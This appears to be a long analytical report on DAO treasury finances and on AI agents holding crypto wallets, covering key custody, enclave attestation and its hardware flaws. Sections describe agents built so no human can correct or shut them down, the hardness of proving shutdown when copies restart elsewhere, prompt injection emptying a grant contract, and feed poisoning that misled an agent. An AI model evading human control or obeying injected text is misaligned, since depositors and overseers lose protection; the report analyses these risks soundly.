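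Much of the reported growth in DAO treasuries has come from the DAOs' own tokens rising in price. In the 25 treasuries that DL News studied, the average share of own tokens rose from about 66 percent to about 75 percent by mid-2025 as crypto prices rose, then dropped to about 60 percent when prices fell. These changes came from price movements, as most of the DAOs had neither saved more nor spent more. Over the period studied, the treasuries were worth less than half of an earlier peak 57 percent of the time.

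Issuing tokens has been the other big source of treasury funds. Cardano, a blockchain whose coin holders vote on a shared treasury through representatives, puts a share of its newly created coins into that treasury. Balancer issued tokens to attract deposits and found that this can cost more than it brings in. *On the Future of Balancer*, the founder's 2026 post on the closure of the company behind Balancer, says the new tokens diluted existing holders and paid for a circular trade in votes. The founder blames several traders, including Humpy, who had led the attempt on Compound's treasury.

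Fees are the closest thing DAOs have to ordinary business income, but a DAO with a popular service doesn't necessarily have a rich treasury. For its first five years, Uniswap charged traders billions of dollars in fees and passed all of them to the people who had deposited tokens, so the DAO received nothing. At Aave, the company that builds the software argued with the DAO for months over who should get the fees. According to The Defiant, the company eventually proposed sending all revenue from its products to the DAO's treasury.

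Investment returns have been very low. DL News estimates that the 25 treasuries together earn about $6.6 million a year, an average of $264,000 each, from the 8.2 percent of their assets that produce any income. That is a return of about 1.4 percent on the invested part and 0.6 percent on all the outside assets.

DL News projects that the income would rise to $84.7 million if the DAOs invested 30 percent of their treasuries. Most of the increase comes from also assuming a higher return, of about 5 percent. At the current 1.4 percent, investing 30 percent would bring in about $24 million. The DAOs would also first have to sell some of their own tokens or find a way to earn income from them, because other assets make up only about 20 percent of the total. The projection is better read as a sales pitch for active management than as a forecast, though most of the money is idle.

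### Where the money has gone

Most spending goes to salaries, grants and rewards for users. In 2025 Uniswap's token holders approved about $165 million in UNI for the Uniswap Foundation, more than half of it for grants. In August 2026 Cardano paid 120 million of its coins to a single program. DRepTalk's *₳120M leaves the treasury as two governance votes reach their deadline* lists this as the largest withdrawal in DRepTalk's record. The payment took about 8 percent of the treasury and left 1.337 billion coins.

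Whether such payments count as investment depends on what they buy. A grant for software that brings in more fees is a kind of reinvestment, even though it lowers $A$ this year. A grant to a friend of a large voter is closer to a dividend. Outsiders can see the amount and the receiving address on the blockchain, but they can rarely tell from these which kind of grant it was.

DAOs can also pay their token holders openly. Few pay dividends. More often, a DAO buys its own token on the market, which supports the price and gives cash to whoever sells. It may then keep the tokens or destroy them by sending them to an address nobody can use.

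When a DAO buys back its own tokens and keeps them, its accounts become misleading. If a DAO with $820 million of its own token and $180 million of outside assets spends $10 million on a buyback, it then reports $830 million of its own token and $170 million of outside assets. The total is still $1 billion, so it doesn't show that $10 million went to token holders.

### Sky and its government bonds

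Sky, formerly MakerDAO, is the best-known case of a DAO buying conventional investments. It issues a dollar stablecoin to people who deposit collateral or exchange other stablecoins for it. By 2022 it held a large amount of other companies' stablecoins, which earned little. Holders of its governance token voted that year to put $500 million into bonds, 80 percent of it in short-term US government debt, and in 2023 they raised the limit to $1.25 billion. A trust bought the bonds because a smart contract can't open a brokerage account.

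Sky's bonds back stablecoins that other people can redeem, so DL News overstates what Sky owns when it describes holdings like these as resembling an endowment. Suppose Sky has $1 billion of bonds paying 4 percent, and $1 billion of its stablecoins are in circulation. The bonds earn $40 million a year. If Sky pays $25 million in interest to people who save in its stablecoin and $8 million in running costs, only the remaining $7 million adds to its own capital.

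Sky keeps some of its surplus in a reserve against losses on its loans. In 2023, its token holders set a $50 million target for the reserve and adopted a rule to spend anything above it on the DAO's token. They have changed the details several times since, and Sky spent nearly $80 million on its own token in roughly the first ten months of 2025.

That makes Sky a profitable DAO with real reserves, and it has lasted longer than most. But the reserve has a target size, like an insurer's. Under the 2023 rule, a surplus above that target went to the token holders, whereas a fund built to grow for no one would have used it to buy more bonds.

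### The ENS endowment

The DAO behind the Ethereum Name Service comes closer to saving for the long term. It charges $5 a year for a name of five or more letters and more for a shorter one. During the boom of 2021 and 2022 it took in far more than it spent. In November 2022 its token holders hired an investment manager for an endowment. In March 2023 they funded it with 16,000 ether, worth about $25 million, and they added more later.

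ENS also has a constitution, which requires income to go first to running and improving the name service. Any surplus may fund other projects that benefit the public. Token holders have no right to any of the income. Two-thirds of the votes can amend the constitution, so these rules last as long as most of the large voters support them.

An endowment of this size covers only part of the DAO's costs. DL News put the return from staking ether at 3 to 4 percent in 2024. At that rate, 16,000 ether earns between 480 and 640 ether a year, or about $1.2 million to $1.6 million at a price of $2,500. ENS Labs, the company that develops the service, had a budget of $9.7 million a year from 2025. To fund ENS Labs alone at a 4 percent return, the endowment would need to hold more than $240 million.

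Most of ENS's reported wealth is its own token. Blockchain Research Lab valued the treasury at $578 million in September 2023, when the treasury held 71 percent of all ENS tokens. The endowment is therefore a small part of the treasury, but it is the part that tests the idea of capital without an owner. ENS reinvested its surplus in the endowment because its voters chose to, under a rule they could have repealed.

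### Uniswap turns on its fees

Uniswap's holders made the opposite choice on a much larger scale. Nobody can rewrite the contracts behind the older versions of its exchange, but they include a switch that lets the DAO divert part of the fees. The holders left it off for years, partly because they feared that turning it on would lead American regulators to treat UNI as a security. In November 2025 Uniswap Labs and the Uniswap Foundation proposed turning it on. The vote ended in late December with more than 125 million UNI in favor and 742 against.

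On the second version of the exchange, traders still pay 0.3 percent, but depositors get 0.25 percent and the remaining 0.05 percent goes elsewhere. On a day with $1 million of trades, the exchange still collects $3,000, but depositors get $2,500 of it instead of all of it. Someone who supplied 2 percent of the pool receives $50 instead of $60.

The diverted $500 goes into a contract, not the treasury. The contract releases its contents only to someone who destroys a set amount of UNI. If it holds $21,000 of various tokens and the required UNI costs $20,000, a trader can buy the UNI, destroy it, take the tokens and make $1,000. As long as it's profitable, somebody will do this without any instruction from the DAO. The income therefore reduces the supply of UNI, which gives each remaining token a slightly larger share of the votes and of the benefit from future fees.

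The same vote destroyed 100 million of the treasury's UNI, then worth almost $600 million, to make up for the years in which the switch was off. By Hasu's reasoning, the DAO lost almost no capital, because it had never sold those tokens and could issue more later if its holders agreed. The effect on income matters more, because Uniswap had finally found a way to collect money from its traders and its holders arranged for none of it to accumulate in the treasury.

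### When members can leave with their share

Nouns is a DAO whose individual members can withdraw money without winning a vote to pay everyone. It has auctioned one cartoon portrait, called a Noun, every day since August 2021. The proceeds go to its treasury, and each Noun carries one vote. Members spent freely on art, charity and publicity, and by 2023 many disliked how the money was being spent.

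Some DAOs have an exit rule called "ragequit", which *The ins and outs of decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs)* (Rikken, Janssen and Kwee, 2023) defines as a member's ability to leave at any time with a proportional share of the funds. Nouns adopted a collective version in 2023. If the owners of at least 20 percent of the Nouns signed up, they could move their share of the treasury to a new DAO, whose members could then cash out. This was meant to protect a minority from a majority that wanted to take or waste the money.

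In September 2023, the owners of 472 Nouns, more than half of the total, left the DAO with about 16,757 ether, worth some $27 million. They got about 35.5 ether per Noun. Nouns had been selling for less than that, so anyone who had bought one for 30 ether made a profit of about 5.5 ether by leaving. Many of those who left had bought Nouns to make this profit and had little interest in the DAO's projects.

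The same calculation applies to any DAO whose holders can pay themselves. If its outside assets are worth $A$, people other than the DAO hold $N$ tokens, and a token costs $p$, then a buyer who can force a payout gains

$$\frac{A}{N} - p$$

on each token, before costs. Whenever that number is positive and large enough, it pays to buy tokens and vote to close the DAO. A treasury is safe from this only while the market expects the holders to gain more by leaving the money where it is. Saving makes the problem worse, because each dollar added to $A$ raises the reward for breaking up the treasury unless the token's price rises with it.

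### DAOs that close and pay out

Aragon, a project that made software for running DAOs, sold tokens in 2017 for 275,000 ether, then worth about $25 million. In September 2023, Blockchain Research Lab noted that Aragon's treasury was worth nearly as much as all of its tokens. Investors had been buying the tokens and pressing for access to the money, and Aragon's leaders had already stepped in to prevent what they called a hostile takeover.

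In November 2023, the Swiss association that controlled Aragon's treasury decided to dissolve. It offered token holders 86,343 ether, worth about $155 million, at a fixed rate of 0.0025376 ether per token. The payout was less than a third of the ether Aragon had raised, but it was worth about six times the original dollar value of the full amount, so the growth had come from the price of ether and not from Aragon's business.

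The association made this decision without a vote of the token holders, although the outcome was still a payment to them. Davó reports that Aragon's DAO afterwards voted to take legal action against the founders. The case therefore shows more about who can act when a legal entity has the money than about what voters do with a treasury.

Balancer's holders voted in spring 2026 to cut the DAO's budget to $1.9 million a year, for the equivalent of 12.5 full-time staff. Members expected about $1.22 million a year in fees. Under *[BIP-919] BAL Tokenomics Revamp*, all of those fees would go to the treasury, including the share that had gone to people who locked their tokens. danielmk, 0xDanko and colleagues' *[BIP-918] Operational Restructuring for Balancer* projects that the annual shortfall will drop from about $2.6 million to $0.7 million, and that the treasury will last about nine years in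 the neutral scenario.

It lasted about six months before Balancer's token holders gave up. A hack in November 2025 had taken around $128 million from users' deposits, and revenue hadn't grown as hoped. By then the token had lost more than 99 percent of its 2021 peak value, according to The Defiant. Under the plan described in The Block's *Balancer proposes winding down protocol and distributing treasury to BAL holders* (2026), holders will be able to destroy their tokens from the end of May 2027 in return for a proportional share of a treasury worth at least $9 million. Harrison (2026) reports in *Abracadabra blames hacks for shutdown amid ‘looting’ claims* that the vote passed in September.

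With $9 million, Balancer could have closed its $0.7 million gap only by earning almost 8 percent a year on its assets. It could also have lost money slowly for years, as some foundations do, but its holders chose to take the cash. They also decided that any share left uncollected after six months goes to the people who collected theirs.

Balancer was one of several crypto projects to shut down in 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack*). Aura, a service built on Balancer's voting system, lost its purpose when Balancer decided to abandon that system. A *Proposal* on Aura's forum called for closing the DAO and dividing its treasury among its token holders.

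Closing a DAO can take very little money. The lending service Abracadabra once had more than $6 billion in deposits. The first proposal to close it had drawn only two votes by its last day and failed. According to *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026), the DAO then cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000, and the second vote passed in October.

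### How much holders have left to grow

There appears to be no complete count of how much income DAOs have reinvested, and the cases above are the famous ones. Still, they suggest that the premise is false for DAOs in general. In most DAOs, a majority of the votes cast can withdraw the surplus, and those votes often belong to a few large holders. ENS has saved for the long term, and Sky has kept a reserve and passed on much of the rest. Uniswap's holders arranged to benefit from the new fees as soon as they came in, most Nouns owners left with their money, and Balancer's holders chose to divide what remained.

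Many young companies also reinvest for years before paying a dividend, because their shareholders expect to take out more later. A DAO with good prospects might do the same. If its token holders reinvest for that reason, the treasury still has owners, who are waiting for a larger payout. For the surplus to stay in permanently, the founders would have to remove the voters' power to pay themselves, including indirectly through buybacks, grants and salaries.

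Few DAOs survive long enough for reinvestment to matter much. Rikken and colleagues followed 1,635 DAOs and found that 124, or 7.5 percent, had been active in the six months to March 2021. Many of the others were tests that their creators never meant to use. All 68 DAOs known to have more than 20 token holders had shown some activity, and among the busiest DAOs, those with more than 20 holders were more likely to survive. But DAOs that are doing well also attract more holders, so adding holders may not improve a DAO's chances of survival.

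Davó's study of DAOstack, a service for creating DAOs, excludes obvious test DAOs by counting only those with at least one proposal and at least three voters. Of these 23 DAOs, nine lasted more than a year and four lasted more than two. DAOstack raised $30 million in 66 seconds in 2018, and all activity on it had ended by 2023. On two rival services, Aragon and DAOhaus, fewer than 5 percent of DAOs were active in the year to June 2024.

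Meneguzzo, Schifanella and colleagues examined a list of 5,999 DAOs in *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) and found only two that met their standard for recent voting on a blockchain. That standard excluded DAOs that vote on ordinary websites, as about half of the large ones do. The researchers also easily found 50 active DAOs by searching blockchains directly, so the result mostly shows that lists of DAOs are full of abandoned ones.

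Money can remain in an abandoned DAO's contracts if only a vote can move it and the voters have left. It usually produces no surplus, because nobody is left to invest it. The large treasuries have lasted longer than the typical DAO, but not long by the standards of an endowment. Sky's first stablecoin dates from December 2017. Money left untouched since then at a steady return of 6 percent would have grown by about two-thirds, which is less than many DAO tokens gain or lose in a single year.

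## Who holds the keys when an AI agent has a wallet

Token holders can usually vote to take money out of a DAO's treasury. An AI agent's wallet may have no voters, so whether a person can empty it depends on who has the private key and who can change the software that uses it. People say that an AI "has a wallet" in at least four situations:

- A user lets the agent spend from the user's own wallet or exchange account, usually up to a limit.
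- The agent uses a wallet whose private key its creator, or a group of people, also has.
- A program generates the private key inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to see.
- A smart contract holds the money and pays it out according to what the agent decides.

| Arrangement | Who has legal title | Who can move the money | Who is entitled to the surplus | Who can end it |
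|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending permission | The user | The user, and the agent up to its limits | The user | The user, or the company that provides the wallet |
| Key with the creator or a group | Most likely the creator, or whomever the group acts for | The key holders, and the agent if they let it | Most likely the same people | The key holders |
| Key made in an enclave | Unclear | The program in the enclave, and anyone who can replace that program | Unclear | Whoever runs the machine or can replace the program |
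| Contract that pays on an agent's output | Disputed for the contract itself; depositors may keep a claim to their deposits | Whoever supplies the output, within the contract's rules | Whoever the code pays, which may be nobody | Anyone who can change the contract, if such a person exists |

Only the enclave and the contract could produce capital without an owner, because in the other two arrangements a person can take the money at any time.

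### A spending permission from the user

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts private keys with the credentials programs use for ordinary web services, which a service can restrict to certain actions and cancel later. A spending permission puts similar limits on an agent.

Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets in February 2026. The product lets an AI agent send, trade and earn tokens without a person approving each transaction. The user can cap the agent's spending per session and per transaction. If the caps are $50 per session and $10 per transaction, somebody who tricks the agent could take $50 in five payments. If this happens in a new session every day and nobody notices for 30 days, the loss reaches $1,500, so the user still has to check on the agent or keep little money in the wallet.

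According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets*, the private keys stay in the company's infrastructure and the language model never sees them. The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents* adds that enclaves secure the keys and that the wallets are "non-custodial", which normally means the provider can't spend the money. The enclave here protects the key from the AI and the user stays in charge, so a company's use of enclaves doesn't show that its agents are independent. Coinbase also screens payments and blocks those that look high-risk.

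Coinbase for Agents followed on June 11, 2026. It lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade from a person's existing Coinbase account. The user can let the agent use the main account or give it a separate portfolio, where it can't see the user's other holdings. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) reported that users set spending limits when they connect an agent. But in its launch post, Coinbase promised only that users would "soon" be able to set a maximum trade size, a spending limit and a list of what the agent may interact with. At launch, the firmest limit on an agent's spending was probably the amount of money in its separate portfolio.

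The agent's portfolio still belongs to the user, who can take back any unspent funds and keep whatever the agent earns. Coinbase compares the arrangement to giving the agent a gift card instead of a bank account, though a gift card belongs to the person who receives it.

MetaMask, a maker of wallet software, has a similar product for agents, with one mode that keeps the keys on a server. The company promises to cover up to $10,000 in losses on transactions it has deemed safe, which assumes there is a customer who can claim the money.

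### A key that the creator keeps

Someone who builds an agent can generate a private key and let the agent's software use it. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that this is fairly simple if the agent runs on the builder's own phone or laptop. But large language models often need more computing power than those devices have, so the agent moves to a computer that somebody else runs, and its key may go with it.

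Software that connects AI agents to blockchains can easily leak secrets. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, classified 377 problem reports from 75 such projects. Missing security controls were the most common problem, with 118 reports. In one case, a program wrote its credentials for an online service into its ordinary logs. If a wallet's private key leaked this way, anyone who read the logs could spend the money as easily as the creator. Some projects have responded to authorization problems by moving signing into a separate component and adding a confirmation step.

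A multisig reduces the risk from one leaked key. Suppose an agent holds one of five keys, four people hold the others, and any three keys can approve a payment. The agent needs two of the people to agree before it can pay anyone, but any three of the people can pay without the agent.

A wallet that only the agent controls looks the same from outside as one whose creator keeps a copy of the key. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes the chatbot Truth Terminal as managing its own wallet, but also says that the chatbot's creator considered a trust to hold the assets, which suggests that he could move them.

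### What an enclave can prove

An enclave is supposed to let a creator prove that no such copy exists. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract (2026)* calls remote attestation the defining capability of this hardware, meaning that somebody far away can check which code a genuine enclave is running. For a wallet, the check works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each processor and issues a certificate for the signatures that the processor makes with it.
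2. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the code inside.
3. The code generates the wallet's private key and outputs only the address.
4. The processor signs a statement that contains the hash and the address.
5. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the hash with that of the program's published code.

If everything matches, a genuine processor was running the published program, and that program supplied the address. Changing a single character of the code would have produced a different hash.

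Someone still has to read the code, because an attestation is equally valid whether the program generates its own key or accepts one from its creator, who may have kept a copy. They also have to confirm that the program never outputs the key and has no backup that a person could open.

The machine's operator can still switch off an agent that runs in an enclave. Allen and colleagues divide computer security into integrity (the program runs as written), confidentiality and availability. They say enclaves provide integrity and confidentiality, and they describe availability as a key feature of blockchains.

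One of the first agents built this way was TEE_HEE, which posted on X. Its makers wanted to prove that no human controlled it after setup, so they put the password of its X account and the private key of an Ethereum address inside secure hardware. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes the agent as having exclusive ownership of the account. This can only mean that the agent alone had the password, because X can suspend any account.

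### Whom the secret depends on

With an enclave, outsiders no longer have to trust the agent's creator to delete a key, but they do have to trust several other parties.

They rely on the manufacturer to say which processors are genuine. If an employee or a government got the manufacturer to certify a fake one, false reports from that processor would pass the check. They also rely on the host, the company or volunteer that runs the machine. The host isn't supposed to be able to read the enclave, but it has physical access to the processor.

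Control of an agent's wallet often depends largely on who can update the agent's code. Phala, a company that rents out enclaves, says an agent's code is sealed after launch unless the developer deploys a new signed version. If the new version can use the old wallet, whoever controls updates can make it send the money anywhere without seeing the private key. If the new version can't use the old wallet, nobody can repair a faulty agent without losing the money in it.

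A developer at a decentralized cloud company told Hu and colleagues that the firm lets a single key holder, a multisig or a DAO govern an agent's updates. In terms of ownership, an agent whose updates need approval from three of five people differs little from a wallet that needs three of five signatures. Upgradeable smart contracts have the same problem, because whoever chooses the code controls the money.

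The provider of the language model can also influence an agent's payments. An agent can run a model with openly published weights inside the enclave. Phala also lists Claude among the models its agents can use, provided they run inside the enclave. But Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so an ordinary developer has to send questions to outside servers. Those servers never receive the private key, but the text they return determines what the agent signs. A provider that altered or withheld the answers could therefore redirect or stop the payments.

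Even when an agent's key is secret, strangers can influence how the agent uses it through what the agent reads. In an experiment that one developer described to Hu and colleagues, people filled an agent's social media feed with posts about a token until the agent believed it owned the token.

### Flaws in the hardware

Researchers have broken enclaves several times. In 2018 Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues showed in *Foreshadow* that software could extract secrets from Intel's enclaves, including the key a processor uses to sign attestations. Intel released fixes. In 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers, using physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their enclaves are designed to prevent.

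Someone with a stolen attestation key could sign a statement that a wallet's private key was made in an enclave when it is on a laptop. An enclave flaw that exposes attestation keys therefore undermines both the secrecy of the wallet's key and the evidence that it was ever secret.

The theft of a private key might also go unnoticed, because a thief with a copy can wait for the wallet's balance to grow before using it. A year without losses therefore doesn't show that the agent has the only copy.

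This is a particular problem for capital that is supposed to grow, because an attack on an enclave costs about the same whether the wallet holds $200 or $10 million. Few people would spend weeks of work and $1,000 on equipment to steal $200, but $10 million might tempt even a host with a good reputation. Splitting the key among enclaves at several hosts would make theft harder, although a flaw in one manufacturer's design could affect all of them.

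Even a good attestation therefore can't prove that no human holds an agent's key. It shows at most that the system was designed not to give anyone the key, and that nobody is known to have extracted it since.

### Contracts that pay on an agent's output

A smart contract has no private key to extract. Suppose a contract holds $100,000 for grants and pays $2,000 to each applicant whom an AI model scores above 80 out of 100. The model is too large to run on the blockchain, so a person or a program has to send its scores to the contract.

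The simplest version accepts any score signed with one chosen key, so whoever holds that key controls the grants. A stricter version also requires proof that the chosen model produced the score from the application. An enclave can provide this proof, as can some newer mathematical methods.

The proof lets the grant contract verify that the model gave an applicant 84 points, but not that the applicant deserved them. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about oracles, the services that bring outside data to a blockchain. An oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it's raining. *Agent-to-Agent Finance (2026)* also warns that a blockchain doesn't solve prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. An applicant who did this successfully would get $2,000, and 50 such applications would empty the contract.

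Still, the contract's rules limit the agent as well as the people around it, whereas an agent with its own private key could send the whole $100,000 in a single payment.

If nobody can change the contract or withdraw from it, the money may get stuck. For example, if the provider retired the model, the contract could never receive another valid score, and the remaining money would stay there forever.

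DeepGov is a project that uses language models to help distribute public funding. Its cofounder David Dao says that anyone can see how its "AI politicians" are set up and rerun their predictions. According to Hu and colleagues, he also wants humans to stay in control, with the models assisting the people who make the decisions rather than replacing them.

### Why people build agents they can't control

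Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed agents on blockchains or in enclaves, and analyzed recordings of ten public talks, eight from a 2025 Ethereum summit. The interviewees were mostly developers and founders. Five worked for companies that provide the decentralized computing such agents rent, so they had a commercial reason to speak well of it.

Their main motive was distrust of people. One developer said that investors trust an agent more when no human has its keys, because its creators can't suddenly sell off its tokens. Another said that people who deposit money with an agent need cryptographic proof that nobody can hijack it. The creator of a social app liked that an agent can keep carrying out a policy after the people who wrote it have left, and that nobody has to get up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction.

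The isolation that prevents a creator from stealing the money also prevents the creator from correcting the agent. A language model can generate false information, misinterpret a message or be tricked. A kill switch would let somebody stop the agent, but that person would then have power over it, and investors would again have to trust a human. Hu and colleagues call this a governance dilemma.

As compromises, the interviewees suggested letting human "counselors" veto unusual or risky actions while leaving routine ones to the agent, or letting a group of key holders freeze it. Spore.fun, a platform where agents create new agents, automatically stops an agent's server if the market value of the agent's token falls for two weeks. An automatic rule removes the need to trust a person, but a token's price is a poor indicator of whether the agent is doing harm.

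A kill switch also has to work, but one developer said it is very hard to prove that someone has shut an agent down for good, since another copy might start elsewhere.

The dilemma is less severe in practice than the paper's general claims suggest. Hu and colleagues write that these agents can run forever as long as they pay for their computing, and that no higher power can shut them down. But several of their interviewees said that people can stop an agent by cutting off the services it relies on, and one thought this was true of most agents today. Another observed that the models aren't on a blockchain and that many interactions take place on centralized platforms. So an agent may be out of its creator's control and still depend on companies that can stop it.

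### How many agents have no human key holder

Nobody appears to have counted AI agents by who holds their keys, but the evidence suggests that spending permissions and keys kept by creators are by far the most common arrangements in 2026. The products from Coinbase and MetaMask assume a human customer. Qu and colleagues write that people still think of most agent systems as "delegated programs", which users launch and give goals to. *Toward Web 4.0* classifies existing work on agents and blockchains by how independent the agents are, and agents that fund themselves from revenue fall in one of the emptiest parts.

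The public registries for agents don't settle who holds an agent's keys. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 registrations under the ERC-8004 standard on 26 blockchains in August 2026. Such totals are rough, because Jin and colleagues counted 40,591 registrations on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, whereas Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, had counted 50,985 there in May.

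Most registrations don't lead to a working agent. Xiong and colleagues examined 173,473 of them on three blockchains. Only 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. That is roughly 12,000 agents in all.

The registry's default settings favor human ownership. Each registration is a token whose owner can sell it, and the agent's payments go to the owner's address until the owner changes it. The first 10,000 agents on Ethereum belonged to 394 wallets, and ten of those wallets had 51.4 percent of the agents, according to *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum (2026)*. Some large owners are platforms that register agents for other people, so this concentration doesn't mean that a few people run all the agents.

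Even if an agent's payment address is separate from its owner's, the agent may not control it, because one person can control both. Jin and colleagues found that 445 of 605 wallets linked to agents had sent at least one successful transaction between January and August 2026, but a person could have signed any of those transactions.

ERC-8004 also provides for a registry in which independent checkers could record enclave attestations. The registry might eventually be used to count agents whose keys were made in enclaves, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the main networks by May 2026. For now, anyone who wants a count has to examine each project's attestation separately and find out who can update its code. The number of agents without a human key holder is therefore unknown, but they are probably a very small share of the total. Agents whose code no human can replace are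 likely to be even fewer.

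## What AI agents with wallets have earned, kept and spent

Few AI agents have wallets whose keys no person holds, but several agents with human key holders have had wallets worth thousands or millions of dollars. The money came from donors, token speculators, founders and, in a few cases, customers. The source matters because self-perpetuating capital has to cover its costs every year, and a donor may give only once.

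### Truth Terminal and the strangers who paid it

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, released on X in 2024 to post crude jokes and philosophical musings. Ayrey fine-tuned an open Llama model on conversations with a modified version of Claude, according to *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview by the research group CIP. The bot often promoted a mock religion based on an obscene image from the early web.

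That summer Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, began joking with the bot and then gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, as Burt Helm reported for The Information. The money had no conditions, and Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) call it a grant in *Truth Terminal*.

When Andreessen asked where to send the gift, the bot made up a Bitcoin address, and nobody could have spent coins sent there. According to *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an article on the Argentine news site MDZ, Ayrey made a working wallet, gave the bot's software access to it and corrected the post. The bot's first purchase was access to an image generator, for which it paid Ayrey $1,000. It isn't clear how much control the bot had over this wallet. The Daily Dot reported that 0.866 bitcoin arrived and that most of it then moved through other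 wallets.

Much larger sums came from strangers. In October 2024 an anonymous person created Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) on pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a token on the Solana blockchain. GOAT is a memecoin, a token whose price depends mainly on excitement around a joke. The bot endorsed it, and in little more than a week the quoted value of all GOAT tokens was over $500 million, according to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024). Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that the bot issued GOAT itself, but most accounts, including Horowitz and Andreessen's, credit an anonymous developer.

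People sent the bot GOAT and then other memecoins, hoping for a mention that would raise the price. Ayrey set up a Solana wallet to receive them but didn't give the bot access to it, MDZ reports, so a person had to approve any spending. According to IQ.wiki, he said he would manage the wallet until a legal entity could take over.

Ayrey also influenced what the bot wrote. He told CIP that he chooses among the branches of text the model produces and continues from the parts he likes. He also benefited financially, disclosing on October 21, 2024, that he held 1.25 million GOAT of his own, worth roughly $375,000 at that week's price. He said that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity.

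### What the tokens would fetch

The bot's tokens were worth $66 million at their peak, according to MDZ, but other reports put the total nearer $40 million. MDZ doesn't date its figure, and memecoin prices can halve within weeks, so both figures could be right for different days.

The bot's initial GOAT accounts for very little of either total. In mid-October 2024 the bot held about $300,000 of GOAT, when the whole supply was quoted at $150 million, according to a viral summary that the blogger amistrongeryet reproduced. That is 0.2 percent of the supply, which would have been worth $2 million at GOAT's peak of about $1 billion. Nearly all of the rest must have come from later gifts, including a memecoin called Fartcoin.

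Totals like these multiply the number of tokens by the price of the latest trade, so, as with a DAO's own token, they overstate what a large sale would bring in. Most people sell memecoins to a pool, a smart contract that holds both the token and a more established coin. In the common design, the contract sets its prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. If the pool holds $x$ tokens and $y$ dollars' worth of stablecoins, someone who sells it $n$ tokens receives, before fees,

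$$y\,\frac{n}{x+n}.$$

Suppose the pool holds 10 million tokens and $10 million, which makes the quoted price $1, and somebody has another 50 million tokens. A tracking site would list that holding at $50 million. Selling all of it to the pool would bring in $8.3 million and push the price below 3 cents. Even a holder with a billion tokens couldn't get more than the $10 million in the pool.

A holder can do better by selling slowly or privately. In January 2025 Truth Terminal's managers, Ayrey and a finance committee, accepted an anonymous private offer for part of the bot's Fartcoin, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. The buyer agreed not to resell in a way that would affect the market price. Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, put the sale at $25 million and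 reported that Fartcoin still fell 13 percent within a day.

Some of the proceeds went into more GOAT, which made the wallet depend even more on a token whose price rose and fell with the bot's popularity. By late 2025 GOAT had fallen more than 90% from its peak price. Nobody appears to have published a recent estimate of what the whole wallet would sell for.

Truth Collective, a nonprofit foundation that Ayrey set up, is now supposed to manage the assets. It is also meant to protect the bot from outside interference and pay for legal and development work. ChainCatcher describes the foundation as a short-term solution and says the eventual goal is to make the bot an autonomous entity. Until some country's law allows that, people will decide what the foundation does with the money.

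### Lobstar Wilde's thousandfold mistake

Every payment from Truth Terminal's wallet had to go through a person. In February 2026 Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, let an agent called Lobstar Wilde make payments on its own. He gave it a wallet with $50,000 of SOL, Solana's currency, and the goal of becoming a millionaire.

Three days later a stranger on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. According to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies*, the agent apparently meant to send 52,439 tokens of its own memecoin, worth about 4 SOL. It sent 52.4 million, a thousand times as many and about 5 percent of the supply.

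Those tokens had a quoted value of $250,000, and the agent could not reverse the payment. The stranger quickly sold some of the tokens for $40,000. The price later rose, and the original transfer would then have been worth more than $440,000.

Pash supplied the SOL and speculators had given the memecoin its price, so the agent had not earned this money by selling anything. But the mistake shows how quickly an agent with unrestricted control of a wallet can lose what it has. A cap of $500 per payment would have blocked the transfer.

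### ai16z, a fund with an AI out front

Unlike Truth Terminal's supporters, who gave their tokens away, people who bought into ai16z expected an AI to invest for them. The project launched on Solana in October 2024 as an investment DAO fronted by an AI character modeled on Andreessen. Its name was a pun on a16z, his firm's nickname. Members could suggest investments, and the AI was meant to give more weight to people whose earlier suggestions had done well.

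The token peaked at about $2.47 on January 2, 2025, for a total quoted value of more than $2.6 billion. Buyers were paying for a claim on the project's future, and the fund's own investments were worth far less. Andreessen's firm then demanded a name change, and the project became ElizaOS, after its team's free software for building agents.

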